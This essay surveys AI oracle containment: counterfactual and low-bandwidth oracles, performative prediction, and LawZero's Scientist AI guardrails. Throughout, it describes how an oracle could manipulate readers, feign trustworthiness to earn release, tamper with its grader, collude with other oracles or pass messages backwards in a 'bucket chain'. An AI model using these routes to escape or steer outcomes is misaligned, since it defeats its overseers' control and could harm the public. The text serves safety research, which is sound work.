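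The proof is sound, but it concerns a checker that must handle every possible program. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), compares this with mathematics, where no procedure can prove or disprove every statement, yet Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then finishes is predictable, and engineers have formally verified much larger programs, including an operating system. CSER also rejects the added assumption, arguing that developers could build an AI that does not run arbitrary programs because the problems people want solved are not arbitrary.

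The theorem also depends on how containment is defined. It rules out only a perfect filter, one that blocks all harmful outputs and no harmless ones. A control program that blocks every answer is trivial to write and lets no harmful one through. The theorem also allows a less extreme filter that errs towards blocking and loses some good answers. Alfonseca and colleagues accept something close to this when they write that approximate methods could, at best, bring the error rate arbitrarily close to zero without reaching it.

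Time limits weaken the argument further. If the operators stop every run after a fixed number of steps, they can find out whether a program finishes within the limit by running it, so the trick in step 2 no longer works. In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) recommend building AI systems that always halt. They agree that nobody can decide whether an arbitrary AI is aligned, but show that people can build provably aligned systems from a finite set of provably aligned operations. It is much less clear what such an operation would be for a system that answers open questions about medicine.

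Alfonseca and colleagues reply that formal verification works for restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, but they think an AI meant to help with epidemics or climate change can't be so restricted. This is a serious practical difficulty, and CSER agrees that complex programs can have unintended consequences. But the difficulty comes from the complexity of the world and would remain even if the halting problem were solvable. In the 2016 preprint of their paper, Alfonseca and colleagues note that people use smartphones every day without proof that an app won't set off a nuclear war, but they doubt that such practical confidence extends to a superintelligence. Their doubt seems reasonable, but the theorem adds little support for it.

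### Whether the oracle has a reason to manipulate anyone

In the persuasion studies, the researchers told the AI which opinion or petition to promote, then measured how well it did. These results measure the AI's ability to persuade when told to, so they are not evidence that an AI asked about the strength of a bridge would try to influence the engineer.

Defenders of oracles base their reply on this gap. Suppose an oracle's only goal is to answer the current question correctly. Persuading the operator to open the box would not make the answer more correct, so the oracle has no reason to try. It also has no reason to stay silent about certain projects to affect what happens in ten years, or to ask for processors that will arrive after it has finished. If this reply holds, it rules out all three routes, however persuasive the system could be.

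An oracle can do damage through its answers without any change to the box. One that wanted to be released might answer accurately for a year to earn trust. Yudkowsky predicts in an essay for MIRI that a misaligned AI would want to convince its programmers that it was friendly. Inspecting the box's walls and cables would not reveal its motives, so the disagreement is about what the system selects its answers to achieve and how anyone could know.

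This is a problem for supporters of confinement, who proposed the box for systems whose goals people can't verify. Operators can't rely on an oracle's answers unless they know that it cares only about the current answer, and if they knew that, they would need the box much less. The box still has some value as a second barrier in case they misjudge the oracle's motives.

Whether an oracle has a reason to manipulate people also depends on how its answers are scored. Even an oracle with no long-range plan, which cares only about its present reward, can have such a reason if the reward depends on what people do after reading the answer. If a human reader scores the answer, the oracle can gain by influencing that reader. If the score depends on later events, the oracle may do better by influencing those events, as with self-fulfilling predictions, and in one formal model an oracle comes to prefer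 escape.

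## Oracles rewarded only for unread answers, and oracles with few possible answers

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017, revised 2018) presents a model in which an oracle comes to prefer escape. The model assumes that the box is perfect and the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent. Somebody asks a question, and the oracle picks one output from a list. Most outputs end the episode with an ordinary reward, but at least one, called e, eventually leads to the oracle's release, which brings the highest possible reward.

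A system that maximises its reward picks e. This follows almost directly from the assumptions, so it is no evidence that such an output exists in a real laboratory or that a real oracle could find it. Armstrong and O'Rourke chose pessimistic assumptions because nobody knows how persuasive a future AI might be, and a design that is safe in this model doesn't depend on knowing that.

Developers can change the rewards so that e earns nothing, or take e off the list. Armstrong and O'Rourke worked out a design for each.

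The idea behind changing the rewards appeared in an earlier forum post, *The germ of an idea*. The post starts from an AI that is indifferent to explosives its keepers might use against it, and so doesn't change its behaviour because of them. It suggests making an oracle indifferent in the same way to whether anyone reads its message. One reader recalled that Wei Dai, a regular writer on AI safety, had proposed something similar two years before. The reader also repeated an old objection that such an oracle forecasts a world that can't read its forecasts, and these become less relevant the more the oracle helps humanity.

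### Rewarding only the answers that nobody reads

Operators could remove the motive for escape by shutting the oracle down before anyone reads its answer. As in the sealed-room design, BoMAI, its reward would then be final. But the oracle would also have no reason to answer well, because it would be off before anyone could tell whether it was right. The counterfactual oracle keeps the early shutdown for most episodes and adds a rare exception in which accuracy counts:

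1. Somebody asks for the value of some quantity F, such as a company's share price in three months.
2. The oracle gives an answer, o.
3. A random device decides whether to erase the answer. It does so with a small probability p, say 1 in 100.
4. If there is no erasure, the oracle gets a reward of 0 and shuts down. Only then do people read the answer.
5. If there is an erasure, nobody ever reads the answer. An automatic system stores it, waits three months, compares it with the true price and rewards the oracle for accuracy.

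The reward is therefore

R = I_E × S(F, o),

where I_E is 1 if an erasure happens and 0 if it doesn't, and S is a proper scoring rule. A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster does best, on average, by reporting its true expectation. A common one is the squared error with a minus sign, S = −(F − o)². Let m be the expected value of F in episodes with an erasure. The oracle's expected reward is then

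−p × [variance of F + (m − o)²],

where the variance also refers to episodes with an erasure. The oracle can't change p, because the random device ignores its answer. It can't change m or the variance either, because in those episodes nobody reads the answer. That leaves the last term, which disappears when o = m. For example, if an unread forecast leaves the price equally likely to be 4 or 10, answering 7 gives an expected squared error of 9, while answering 10 gives 18.

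The squared error is one of a large family. Any strictly convex function g with a derivative g′ gives a proper scoring rule,

S = g(o) + (F − o) × g′(o),

and g(o) = o² gives the squared error, apart from a term in F² that the oracle can't affect.

The oracle now has no reason to choose output e. If people read e, the oracle has already shut down with a reward of 0. If nobody reads it, e releases nothing and is a very poor forecast. An ordinary oracle can reduce its error by making its answer more accurate or by changing events to bring them closer to its answer, and the erasure removes the second option.

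This design does not limit the length of the answer. Operators can ask many questions in one episode and add up the scores. If no erasure occurred, they can also run a new oracle as soon as the previous one has shut down.

### The 26 companies

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design on a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody read the forecast, the first company made a profit of 25, the second 24, and so on down to 0. If people did read it, investors and customers reacted, and the company's profit became 0.7 times that baseline plus 0.6 times the forecast. The network learned only from episodes in which the forecast was erased before anyone read it.

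Its error in those episodes fell to zero, but its error on the forecasts that people read did not. Take the company with a baseline profit of 6. A fully trained network forecasts 6, and if people read the forecast the company makes

0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8.

The forecast is too low by 1.8. More training would not help, because 6 is the correct answer to the question the network learned to answer. The same formula makes every published forecast too low by 30% of the baseline. Across the 26 companies, the mean squared error on published forecasts should therefore settle at about 19, a typical miss of more than 4.

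A forecast x that remains correct after people read it must satisfy x = 4.2 + 0.6x, so x = 10.5. An ordinary forecasting system would reach this forecast without planning to if its developers retrained it after each round on the profits that followed its published forecasts. It would forecast 6, then 7.8, then 8.88, then 9.53, and eventually 10.5. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, describes this cycle, in which a model changes the data and its developers then have to retrain it. The final forecast is accurate, but the company now makes 75% more than it would have if nobody had published a forecast. The effect is harmless here, but the same mechanism could reduce profits if a low forecast scared investors.

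### Predictions that change what they predict

Perdomo and colleagues introduced the term "performative prediction" in 2020 for forecasts that affect their own subject. According to *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), this happens whenever a model's predictions concern people. The effect probably grows with the forecaster's reputation, since people seldom act on a forecast they don't trust. The reputation of AI forecasters is improving. Vivalt (2026) reports in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* that AI has been forecasting geopolitical events better than humans.

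Proper scoring rules guarantee honesty only when the forecast has no influence. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, studied what happens when it does. In one of their examples, a newspaper's AI publishes the probability p that a bank will suffer a run, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money. The true probability after publication is

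p − 1.5 × (p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

Three forecasts (10%, 60% and 90%) are self-consistent, meaning that the true probability equals the published one. The AI could honestly publish any of them, and its choice would largely decide whether the bank survives.

With a squared-error score, the AI does best by announcing that a run is certain, rather than publishing any of the three. That announcement raises the true probability of a run to 94.6%, which gives an expected squared error of 0.054, the lowest available. An honest 10% or 90% has an expected squared error of 0.09. So the AI overstates its confidence and almost certainly destroys the bank, although its developers rewarded only accuracy.

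Oesterheld and colleagues proved that for every strictly proper scoring rule, there are some situations in which the only self-consistent forecast is not the one with the best score. Under fairly mild conditions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never self-consistent, unless it lies at the edge of the range. Errors above 5% to 10% were common in their simulations. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, explains that these rules give higher expected scores when the outcome is more certain, so the forecaster gains by making the world more predictable. For the worst case, Hudson cites a 2023 paper by Hubinger and colleagues and notes that a dead human is much more predictable than a live one.

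Better scoring rules can help with yes-or-no questions. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) constructs a simple class of rules that discourages manipulation in a model with audits. Oesterheld and colleagues found that if the forecast's influence has a known limit, a suitable rule can bring the best report arbitrarily close to a self-consistent one. They also proved that this is impossible with more than two outcomes. Even when such a rule works, it only makes the forecast honest, and an honest forecast of 90% would still probably ruin the bank.

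Another approach is to ask what will happen under each possible response to the forecast. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) gives a simplified Covid example. Policymakers impose social distancing if the published probability of many cases is above one half, and distancing always works. A forecast above one half therefore prevents the outbreak it predicts, while any other forecast lets the outbreak happen, so no published probability can be right. But the forecaster can correctly predict many cases without distancing and few with it.

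Conditional forecasts give the forecaster a new way to manipulate people, because it is scored only on the option they choose. In an example Hudson takes from Othman and Sandholm, one option has a 50% chance of success and the other 25%. The forecaster's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave the actual outcome. If it reports honestly, people choose the better option and its expected score is −0.69. If it claims the better option has only a 20% chance, people choose the worse one, which is more predictable, and its expected score rises to −0.56.

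Hudson's remedy is to use at least two forecasters and score each on its accuracy minus the average accuracy of the others. A forecaster then gains nothing by steering people towards a more predictable option, because that raises every forecaster's accuracy. It does gain, at a rival's expense, by correcting the rival's lie. In small experiments, training on this score could eliminate manipulation that a model had already learned. But the scheme works only while the forecasters have opposed interests. In the escape model, one output could release them all, which would give them a reason to cooperate.

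### Forecasts of a world that nobody warned

The counterfactual oracle avoids these problems because its answer cannot affect the outcome that determines its reward. But it forecasts what would happen if nobody read its answer, and the more influence the oracle has, the more this differs from what happens when people do read it. A forecast of 6 for a company that will make 7.8 is tolerable, but a famous oracle's forecast for a whole stock market might be nearly useless.

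For warnings, however, people need a forecast of what would happen if nobody read it. Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, points out that people who ask an oracle about future risks want predictions that prevent themselves from coming true. In the Covid example, a counterfactual oracle would predict many cases, since nobody would impose distancing without a forecast. People would read this and impose distancing, so the prediction would not come true. The objection is much stronger when readers want to know what will happen after everyone has reacted, such as when they ask where to invest.

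The quality of the answers people read depends entirely on what happens in the episodes where the answer is erased before anyone reads it. If a hospital asks whether a new treatment works, somebody must test the treatment whenever the answer is erased, so that the automatic system has a result to compare with the answer. The hospital must also do without the oracle's advice until that result comes in. It can't ask again, because the first oracle might foresee this and predict a world in which people act on the second answer.

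This takes discipline, because people consult an oracle to get an answer. In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Rubi and Johannes expect operators to repeat a question after an erasure, perhaps in different words. The oracle would then learn from a world that its forecasts on that subject had influenced, which the erasure was meant to prevent.

Learning is also slow. If erasures happen once in every 100 episodes, an oracle that answers 10,000 questions learns from only 100 of them. The oracle would learn faster with more frequent erasures, but people would lose more of its answers.

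Holtman proposed a variant that never actually erases an answer. The oracle learns how the world works from ordinary records, then plans its answer inside an imaginary world where people always see a blank screen. It chooses the answer that best predicts what happens there, and displays that answer in the real world. However, the oracle has to learn how people behave in front of a blank screen from records in which the screen was never blank. Holtman suggests using occasions when people got an answer to an unrelated question, since such an answer is as uninformative about the current question as a blank screen. This seems plausible for routine questions, but less so in an emergency when everyone is waiting for the oracle's advice.

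### The automatic grader

*Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* (Wei Dai, 2019) restates the proposal in machine learning terms. In supervised learning, a system sees a question, gives an answer, and then adjusts to reduce the gap between its answer and the correct one. The counterfactual oracle does this throughout its working life, but only in episodes chosen at random after it has answered, so it can't tell in advance which episodes will be used for training. Random checking of answers also depends on the system not knowing which answers will be checked.

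The scheme then depends on the grader. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, objected in the comments that the grader is a physical machine, so an oracle that cares about its grade might tamper with it. Making the machine hard to tamper with is the boxing problem again. Wei Dai replied that a program that subtracts one stored number from another is a much smaller target than a human reader. That seems right as far as it goes, since the answer has no obvious way to influence a grader that doesn't need to understand it.

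But Wei Dai then conceded that an oracle's good behaviour in episodes where tampering is impossible does not show what its goal is. One oracle might try to reduce the true gap between its forecast and the price, while another tries to reduce the number that the grader reports, and the two would behave identically in those episodes. Even the first oracle could reduce the gap by changing the price if it ever got out of the box. A safe oracle would have to minimise the gap while ignoring any power it has over the price, which Wei Dai called a rather unnatural kind of agent.

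### Other people's oracles

An erasure hides one oracle's answer, but people can still read other oracles' answers. Rubi and Johannes imagine that OpenAI and DeepMind each ask their own counterfactual oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle predicts a world in which its own forecast is missing and the other's is public.

Suppose investors react to either company's forecast as they did in the experiment with the 26 companies, and the baseline profit is again 6. If one forecast disappears, investors still read the other, so each oracle's best answer is 4.2 plus 0.6 times the other's forecast. Both conditions hold only when each oracle answers 10.5, so the two counterfactual oracles together produce the self-fulfilling forecast that each was built to avoid.

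The companies could prevent this by using a single random draw that erases both answers at once. That is easy within one laboratory but much harder among competitors, who would need to agree on which systems count as oracles. Everyone would also lose their forecasts at the same time.

Developers might instead try to make the oracle predict a world in which oracles can't exist. Rubi and Johannes note that nobody knows how to train for this, because no real episode takes place in such a world. The answers would also be useful only for some purposes. Predictions of a world without AI systems might still include good research on AI alignment, but they would help little with policies for delaying the development of AI.

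### Oracles with a short list of answers

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, takes e off the list. The oracle can only choose from answers that its operators believe to be safe, and in the most extreme case it can only say yes or no. Operators could allow more varied answers by estimating the length of the shortest dangerous message and permitting only shorter ones, but nobody has a good estimate of that length. The 200-word messages in the persuasion experiments shifted opinions, but they are far longer than anything a cautious operator would allow.

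People always read this oracle's answer, so it gets its reward in the ordinary way, from what happens afterwards. Suppose the list contains the companies on a stock exchange, and the question is which share will do best over the next week. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest the reward

R = (N − r) / (N − 1),

where N is the number of companies and r is the chosen company's final rank. With ten companies, the oracle gets 1 for naming the best performer, 0.67 for the fourth best and 0 for the worst.

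The oracle can still make its own answer come true, but only if that answer is on the list. Suppose that without any announcement share A would rise by 5%, B by 4% and C by 1%. If the oracle's recommendation adds half a percentage point, only naming A earns the full reward. If it adds two points, naming B lifts B to 6% and past A, so naming either A or B earns the full reward. If it adds ten points, the oracle can name any of the three and be right.

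Armstrong and O'Rourke call a question "top answer preserving" when the answer that would be best if the oracle stayed silent is still the best one when people hear it. In the example, this holds for the half-point effect but not for the larger ones. Under this condition, an announcement can change the world as long as it doesn't change which answer is best. The condition is sensible, but operators can rarely check it in advance, because they would need to know the size of the effect and the gap between the leading candidates.

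The oracle must also care only about its reward in the current episode. Otherwise, it could give a series of answers that are each harmless but dangerous in combination. The number of possible combinations grows quickly with each answer. A 5-bit answer is one of 32 messages, and two such answers make 1,024 combinations. At one minute each, a reviewer would need half an hour to check 32 messages and 17 hours to check 1,024 combinations. The million or so sequences of twenty yes-or-no answers would take two years without a break.

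Using a separate oracle for each part of the answer doesn't solve this. Suppose operators believe 5 bits are safe but have a question with 1,024 possible answers, which takes 10 bits, so they ask one oracle for the first 5 bits and another for the last 5. If they can't grade the first half until they have read the second, neither oracle has received its reward when the full message appears. Each could then supply half of a message that releases them both. The oracles would have to coordinate without communicating, but two copies of the same system might manage that.

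The remedy is to check and reward each part before asking for the next. That works if the parts make sense by themselves. A mechanic can confirm the answer to "Is the fault in the engine?" before asking about the fuel pump. But the first 5 bits of an encoded blueprint mean nothing until the rest arrives, so the design suits diagnosis much better than invention.

### The contest for good questions

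Both designs are safer than an unrestricted oracle partly because people can ask them fewer things. In a 2019 forum post called *Contest*, Armstrong offered $1,000 in prizes for questions that would be both safe and useful. The post gives the example of choosing which of a million AI safety projects to fund. Operators can't grade a recommendation directly because they have nothing to compare it with. They could instead ask a low-bandwidth oracle to pick a project, fund that project and another chosen at random, and reward the oracle if its pick did better after a year. Human opinion alone can decide which did better, because an oracle that can only name a project has little room to flatter the judges.

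According to *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!*, the best questions for counterfactual oracles asked what humans would have achieved by doing some difficult work themselves. Wei Dai won $350 for such ideas. One was to have the oracle predict the highest-rated posts on an AI safety forum over some future period. If there is an erasure, researchers write their posts as usual and a program measures how similar the predicted posts were to the real ones. Otherwise, researchers can read the predicted posts today instead of taking months to write them.

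Wei Dai and a contributor called William_S shared the prize for low-bandwidth questions. Wei Dai proposed using the oracle to predict crime, and William_S proposed using it to criticise plans. Another contributor, cousin_it, suggested asking the oracle to predict a message that people would write to their past selves. They would promise that, if the oracle's answer was erased, they would wait a week and then write the most useful message they could, based on that week's events.

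These are ingenious ways around the restrictions, but they also weaken the design. A simple program can compare two share prices, but a program that judges the similarity of long forum posts is complicated enough for an oracle to find flaws in it. Wei Dai acknowledged this and suggested falling back on a simpler measure if the program proved insecure. People would also be reading thousands of words of advice instead of one number, and their only assurance about the advice is that somebody would have written something similar.

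### Messages from a future hostile AI

That assurance is weaker if the writer might be hostile. One reader asked whether, in the world with the erasure, another AI might have written some of the posts to manipulate people. An accurate oracle would predict those posts too, and people would read them months before that AI existed. This could happen even if the oracle had no bad motive. As a precaution, Wei Dai suggested having the oracle predict a private forum inside a safety research team.

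Wei Dai worries that a hostile AI could manipulate the oracle's reward. Suppose an oracle has to predict the price of wheat a year ahead, and there is some chance that a hostile AI takes over within that year. If the answer had been erased unread, that AI would control the market, the records and perhaps the reward system. It could give the oracle a perfect score for one particular answer, such as a price whose last few digits encode instructions for building the same AI sooner. The hostile AI would gain nothing in its own world, where nobody read the answer, but it would gain in the much more common case where the answer was not erased and people read it.

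cousin_it extended this into what the contest results call a "bucket chain", and won $150 for it. If one oracle forecasts events in a period when a second oracle is in use, and the second forecasts a period that includes a third, a message can pass backwards from one oracle to the next. An AI that would have arisen in decades could in principle influence people today.

This requires several unlikely things at once. The hostile AI must be willing to sacrifice something in its own world for the sake of a world that, from its point of view, never happened, and decision theorists disagree about whether a rational agent would do so. The oracle must also predict all this well enough to work out which answer the AI would reward. The argument is more useful as a reason to keep forecasts short-term than as a prediction of what an oracle would do, because a hostile AI is far less likely to arise and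 seize the reward system in a week than in ten years.

The contest discussion also produced a defence against the chain. Whenever an erasure happens to an oracle that forecasts N days ahead, everyone would stop using all oracles for N days. Erasures are rare, so the interruptions would be too, and insurance could compensate customers. This breaks the chain, but a hostile AI that arises within the N days could still influence the oracle that made the forecast. The defence also requires everyone with an oracle to obey the rule, including whoever would profit most from being the only one still using theirs.

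### What the reward leaves open

The safety argument for both designs assumes that the oracle cares only about the specified reward in the current episode, but training may not produce such an oracle. Rubi and Johannes compare several oracles that would do equally well on historical data, where no forecast could have changed the outcome. One reports its estimates. Another picks whichever answer will get the highest score, and starts to steer events once people read its answers. A third tries to minimise its total errors over all the questions it will ever answer, so it has a reason to discourage people from asking hard ones.

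The counterfactual reward doesn't rule out the third kind. People read the forecast in 99 cases out of 100, so an oracle that optimizes for reward in later episodes could distort it to bring about easier questions in those episodes. It would lose a little accuracy in the rare graded episode but might gain much more reward later.

Rubi and Johannes have some hope that training would favour the honest reporter, because it is simpler. Every good forecaster has to estimate the probabilities, but one that aims for the highest score also has to calculate what to report. They also think it at least plausible that an oracle would care only about the current episode by default. But they know of no way to guarantee or test for either property, and one of them notes that nothing in ordinary training encourages the second. Consequence-invariant training tries to encourage it by never selecting a system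 for the effects of its answers.

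## Predictors trained to have no stake in the outcome

A box restrains a system that may have dangerous goals, and the counterfactual reward is meant to leave it with nothing to gain from pursuing them. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, thinks developers should instead train an oracle that never acquires goals of its own. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, February 2025) proposed such a system, called Scientist AI. In June 2025, Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, to build it.

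The design imitates a theoretical scientist, who explains data without running experiments or hoping for a particular result. *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (Bengio, 2025) compares the design to the laws of physics, which have no preference about what happens to anyone. A perfect simulator of those laws could predict that an asteroid will hit a city without favouring either the collision or its prevention.

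In *The Scientist AI*, LawZero's non-technical overview, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues divide agency into three parts: the actions open to a system, its preferences about outcomes, and its intelligence. They expect that removing any one would make a system much less dangerous. Boxing a system removes most of its actions. Scientist AI would also have few actions, but it is designed mainly to have no preferences about outcomes while keeping its intelligence.

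A predictor may come to prefer some outcomes over others if it is rewarded for pleasing raters or for long-run accuracy. The 2025 proposal and LawZero's later work point to imitation as another possible source of such preferences. Language models learn to imitate text written by people, so they may pick up human drives such as self-preservation.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), which LawZero announced in July 2026, presents the fullest version of the design. The paper is a safety case, a structured argument that a system would be acceptably safe under stated conditions.

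### Keeping claims apart from facts

The first step, which LawZero calls contextualization, is to rewrite the training text as two kinds of record. A factual record contains a direct measurement, the output of a computation or a proven statement. Everything else becomes a record that somebody made a claim, with the source and date attached. For example, "The Sun revolves around the Earth" becomes a record that Ptolemy wrote this, which is true even though the claim is false.

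Suppose somebody flooded the internet with pages claiming that the Earth is flat. An ordinary language model trained on them would become more likely to repeat the claim. A predictor trained on the rewritten text would learn only that many pages make the claim, and it could explain them by somebody having mass-posted them rather than by the Earth being flat.

The rewriting also discourages imitation. A plea not to be switched off becomes a record that someone wrote those words, for the predictor to explain rather than copy. Users can then ask either whether an expert would say something or whether it is true.

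Most text consists of unverified claims, so a predictor would see few verified facts on many subjects. To remedy this, whenever a record states that somebody claimed X, the training procedure has to include "X is true" among the possible causes of the claim, perhaps alongside the author's motives. The predictor then gets practice in judging facts even on subjects where nobody has verified any.

The safety case includes requirements for the rewriting but no finished algorithm for it. Treating doubtful material as a claim is a sensible default, although a forged measurement could still be treated as a fact. The predictor also has to start as a randomly initialized network. Starting from an existing language model would be a valuable shortcut, but it would bring back the imitation that the rewriting is meant to prevent.

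### The Bayesian posterior

The second step is to choose what the predictor should learn from these records. Its target is the Bayesian posterior, which is the probability that a theory deserves after the data have been taken into account. Bayes' rule gives it as

P(theory | data) = P(theory) × P(data | theory) / P(data).

The first term on the right is the prior, the theory's probability before anyone looks at the data. The second is the probability of seeing these data if the theory were true. Dividing by P(data) makes the probabilities of all the theories add up to 1.

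Suppose a drug starts with a 10% chance of working, and ten sellers' websites say that it works. Each site, independently of the others, had a 95% chance of saying so if the drug works and a 90% chance if it doesn't. Together, the ten claims raise the probability that the drug works only to 16%. A single successful trial would raise it from 10% to 64%, if the trial had an 80% chance of succeeding if the drug works and a 5% chance if it doesn't. Keeping track of who made each claim therefore makes a large difference to the answer.

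An ideal Bayesian system answers a question by averaging the predictions of all its theories, weighted by their posterior probabilities. The exact calculation is impossible for theories about the whole world, so a neural network approximates it. The network's training loss, a number that measures error, is zero only when every answer matches the posterior.

Bengio and colleagues call this target honest because the prior, the theories and the data completely determine each answer, and no goal affects what the system reports. Such an answer can still be wrong, because if the data are misleading, the correct posterior will be too.

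According to the 2025 proposal, a theory with a hidden agenda would get a lower prior, because the prior favours short theories and an agenda makes a theory longer. Ten extra bits of description would cut the prior by a factor of 2^10 = 1,024. This is a reasonable argument against an elaborate agenda that has to be described from scratch, but it is weaker if the agenda can reuse something the theory already needs. A theory of human writing, for example, has to describe people who plan and deceive, and adapting that description to a new goal might not take many more bits.

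### Training that ignores consequences

A good training target doesn't determine what a network becomes during training, so the third step, consequence invariance, restricts the training process. No part of that process may reward, penalize or select a predictor because of what its answers cause, or would be expected to cause, once people use them.

Suppose developers have two versions of a crop forecaster that fit the existing data equally well. They release both, and the first has a better record over the next year, partly because farmers followed its forecasts and made them come true. Keeping the first version because of that record would break the rule, and so would choosing it beforehand because a simulation predicted the same result. Developers may add the year's harvests to the data for a later training run, but only as ordinary records to be explained.

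Under this rule, the predictor can still learn to estimate what would happen if somebody published a given answer, as long as nothing rewards it for bringing about a particular result. The design uses these estimates to deal with self-fulfilling predictions. If several answers would each come true once published, separate code chooses among them by a rule that people can inspect. Fornasiere and colleagues acknowledge that estimating the effects of publishing an answer accurately is still an open problem.

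The safety case also gives a mathematical version of the rule, based on swapping futures that are indistinguishable under the prior. In one example, a marker moves left or right along a number line, and a published forecast slightly changes the odds of each direction. Because left and right are mirror images, consequence-invariant training must treat a predictor and its mirror image alike. It therefore can't favour a predictor that pushes the marker towards +5 over one that pushes it towards −5. A predictor that itself has this symmetry can't steer the marker to +5 from both sides, but it could still steer the marker to 0, because 0 is its own mirror image.

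This makes the idea precise, but the protection depends on how many such symmetries the world contains, which the safety case doesn't analyse. A future in which people keep control of AI and one in which they lose it are not obviously mirror images. The plain version of the rule seems more useful in practice, because developers can check their training code for forbidden signals. That rule could be hard to keep over many years, since companies tend to stick with designs whose results they liked.

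### Explanations and the guardrail

A network's immediate answer is not always consistent with its other answers. The fourth step adds an explainer, a component that proposes statements that might be relevant to a question. The predictor then gives each statement a probability and combines these probabilities.

For example, somebody asks whether a bridge will have to close within five years, and the explainer proposes that its cables are corroded. Suppose the predictor puts the chance of corrosion at 30%, the chance of closure with corrosion at 80%, and the chance without it at 10%. The combined answer is

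0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.31.

If the predictor's immediate answer had been 5%, the two would conflict, and training would penalize the inconsistency. The stated reasons therefore help produce the answer, which isn't always true of current language models' explanations.

Fornasiere and colleagues argue that the explainer needn't be trustworthy, because it only makes proposals, which the predictor evaluates. That would be right for a perfect predictor, since correct probabilities lead to the same answer whichever statements the explainer proposes. But a real predictor is approximate, so an explainer that proposed only reassuring considerations might still shift the answer.

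The last step is a guardrail that withholds an answer when its estimated risk is too high. People first specify a harmful event. The predictor estimates the probability of that event both if the system releases the answer and if it stays silent. The guardrail compares the two in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio between the probability of harm and the probability of no harm. If releasing the answer raises the chance of harm from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000, the log-odds rise by about 0.69, and a guardrail with a threshold of 0.5 withholds the answer. It would also withhold an answer that raises the chance from 1 in a million to 2 in a million.

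Limiting the effect of each answer doesn't limit the total effect of many answers. Ten answers that each raise the log-odds of harm by 0.4 would all pass this guardrail. If their effects added up, the log-odds would rise by 4, which takes the probability of harm from 1 in 1,000 to about 5%. Bengio and colleagues treat the safety of the whole series as a separate condition, which somebody must check or assume. Relying on the guardrail also assumes that withholding an answer is safe, which may not be true in a hospital.

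### How cautious the guardrail should be

A guardrail also needs a rule for cases where plausible theories disagree about the risk. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, imagine a committee in which one unknown member has the correct theory. Averaging the members' risk estimates could hide that member's warning. Always using the highest estimate would be safe, but a member with an absurd theory could then block every action. They propose using the highest estimate among the theories that remain reasonably plausible given the data.

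Here is an invented case with three theories about a proposed action:

| Theory | Posterior | Predicted chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 1% |
| B | 25% | 2% |
| C | 5% | 60% |

The weighted average is 4.2%. The cautious estimate is 60% if theory C counts as plausible and 2% if it doesn't. Whether C counts depends on a parameter α. The theories are ranked from most to least probable, and each one counts if its posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of itself and all those above it. C therefore counts when α is 0.04 but not when it is 0.1.

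The main result holds whenever α is smaller than δ times the prior of the true theory. In that case, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, the true theory stays in the plausible set however long the system runs, and so

true chance of harm ≤ highest chance of harm among the plausible theories.

This works even when earlier events influence later ones. If the observations are independent and come from an unchanging source, then after enough data it is sufficient to check only the theory with the largest product of posterior probability and predicted harm. The theorem doesn't establish how much data is enough.

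Both versions require the true theory to be among those considered, with a prior above zero. A lower prior requires a lower α. If the true theory had a prior of 1% and the operators wanted 95% confidence, they would have to set α below 0.0005, which would allow a theory with a posterior of about 1 in 2,000 to block an action. Operators don't know the true theory's prior, so they can't confirm that their α is small enough. The 2026 safety case tries to include the true theory by allowing any theory that can be written as a computer program. That makes it less likely that the true theory is left out, but it also makes the search for plausible theories far larger.

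Bengio and colleagues tested the method in a simple game. On each of up to 25 turns, an agent chooses one of ten actions and collects a reward, but the game ends in an explosion if the reward exceeds a limit. The agent starts out not knowing which of 1,024 possible rules determines the rewards. Over 10,000 games, guardrails with a very low α rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α near 1, explosions were frequent. At values in between, the method sometimes did slightly better than plain averaging and sometimes slightly worse.

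Even a guardrail that knew the true rule failed when it allowed actions with a risk of up to 10%. If every action carried that risk, the chance of an explosion within 25 turns would be

1 − 0.9^25 ≈ 0.93.

The experiment is better evidence for the mathematics than for the method's usefulness, because the agent could do very little under the settings that came with a guarantee.

The method can also help prevent tampering with the grader, a problem that counterfactual oracles share. As long as the instrument that records harm works, the data fit the theories "harm occurred" and "the instrument recorded harm" equally well. With a small enough α, both stay in the plausible set. If, under the first theory, interfering with the instrument counts as harm, that theory's prediction of harm can block the first attempt to tamper.

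### The bound on dangerous predictors

Scientist AI's guardrail gets its harm estimates from the predictor, so a bad enough predictor could let its own dangerous answers through. The central theorem of the safety case concerns how likely training is to produce a dangerous predictor. A predictor is dangerous if its answers, after passing the guardrail, would raise the log-odds of the specified harm by more than a chosen limit, compared with a system that never answered. This increase is measured using the ideal posterior, since nobody has access to the full truth.

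Bengio and colleagues sort all possible predictors into bands with similar training loss. They then prove that

probability of obtaining a dangerous predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when their parameters are random. C_bad is the largest factor by which training can raise the share of dangerous predictors within a band.

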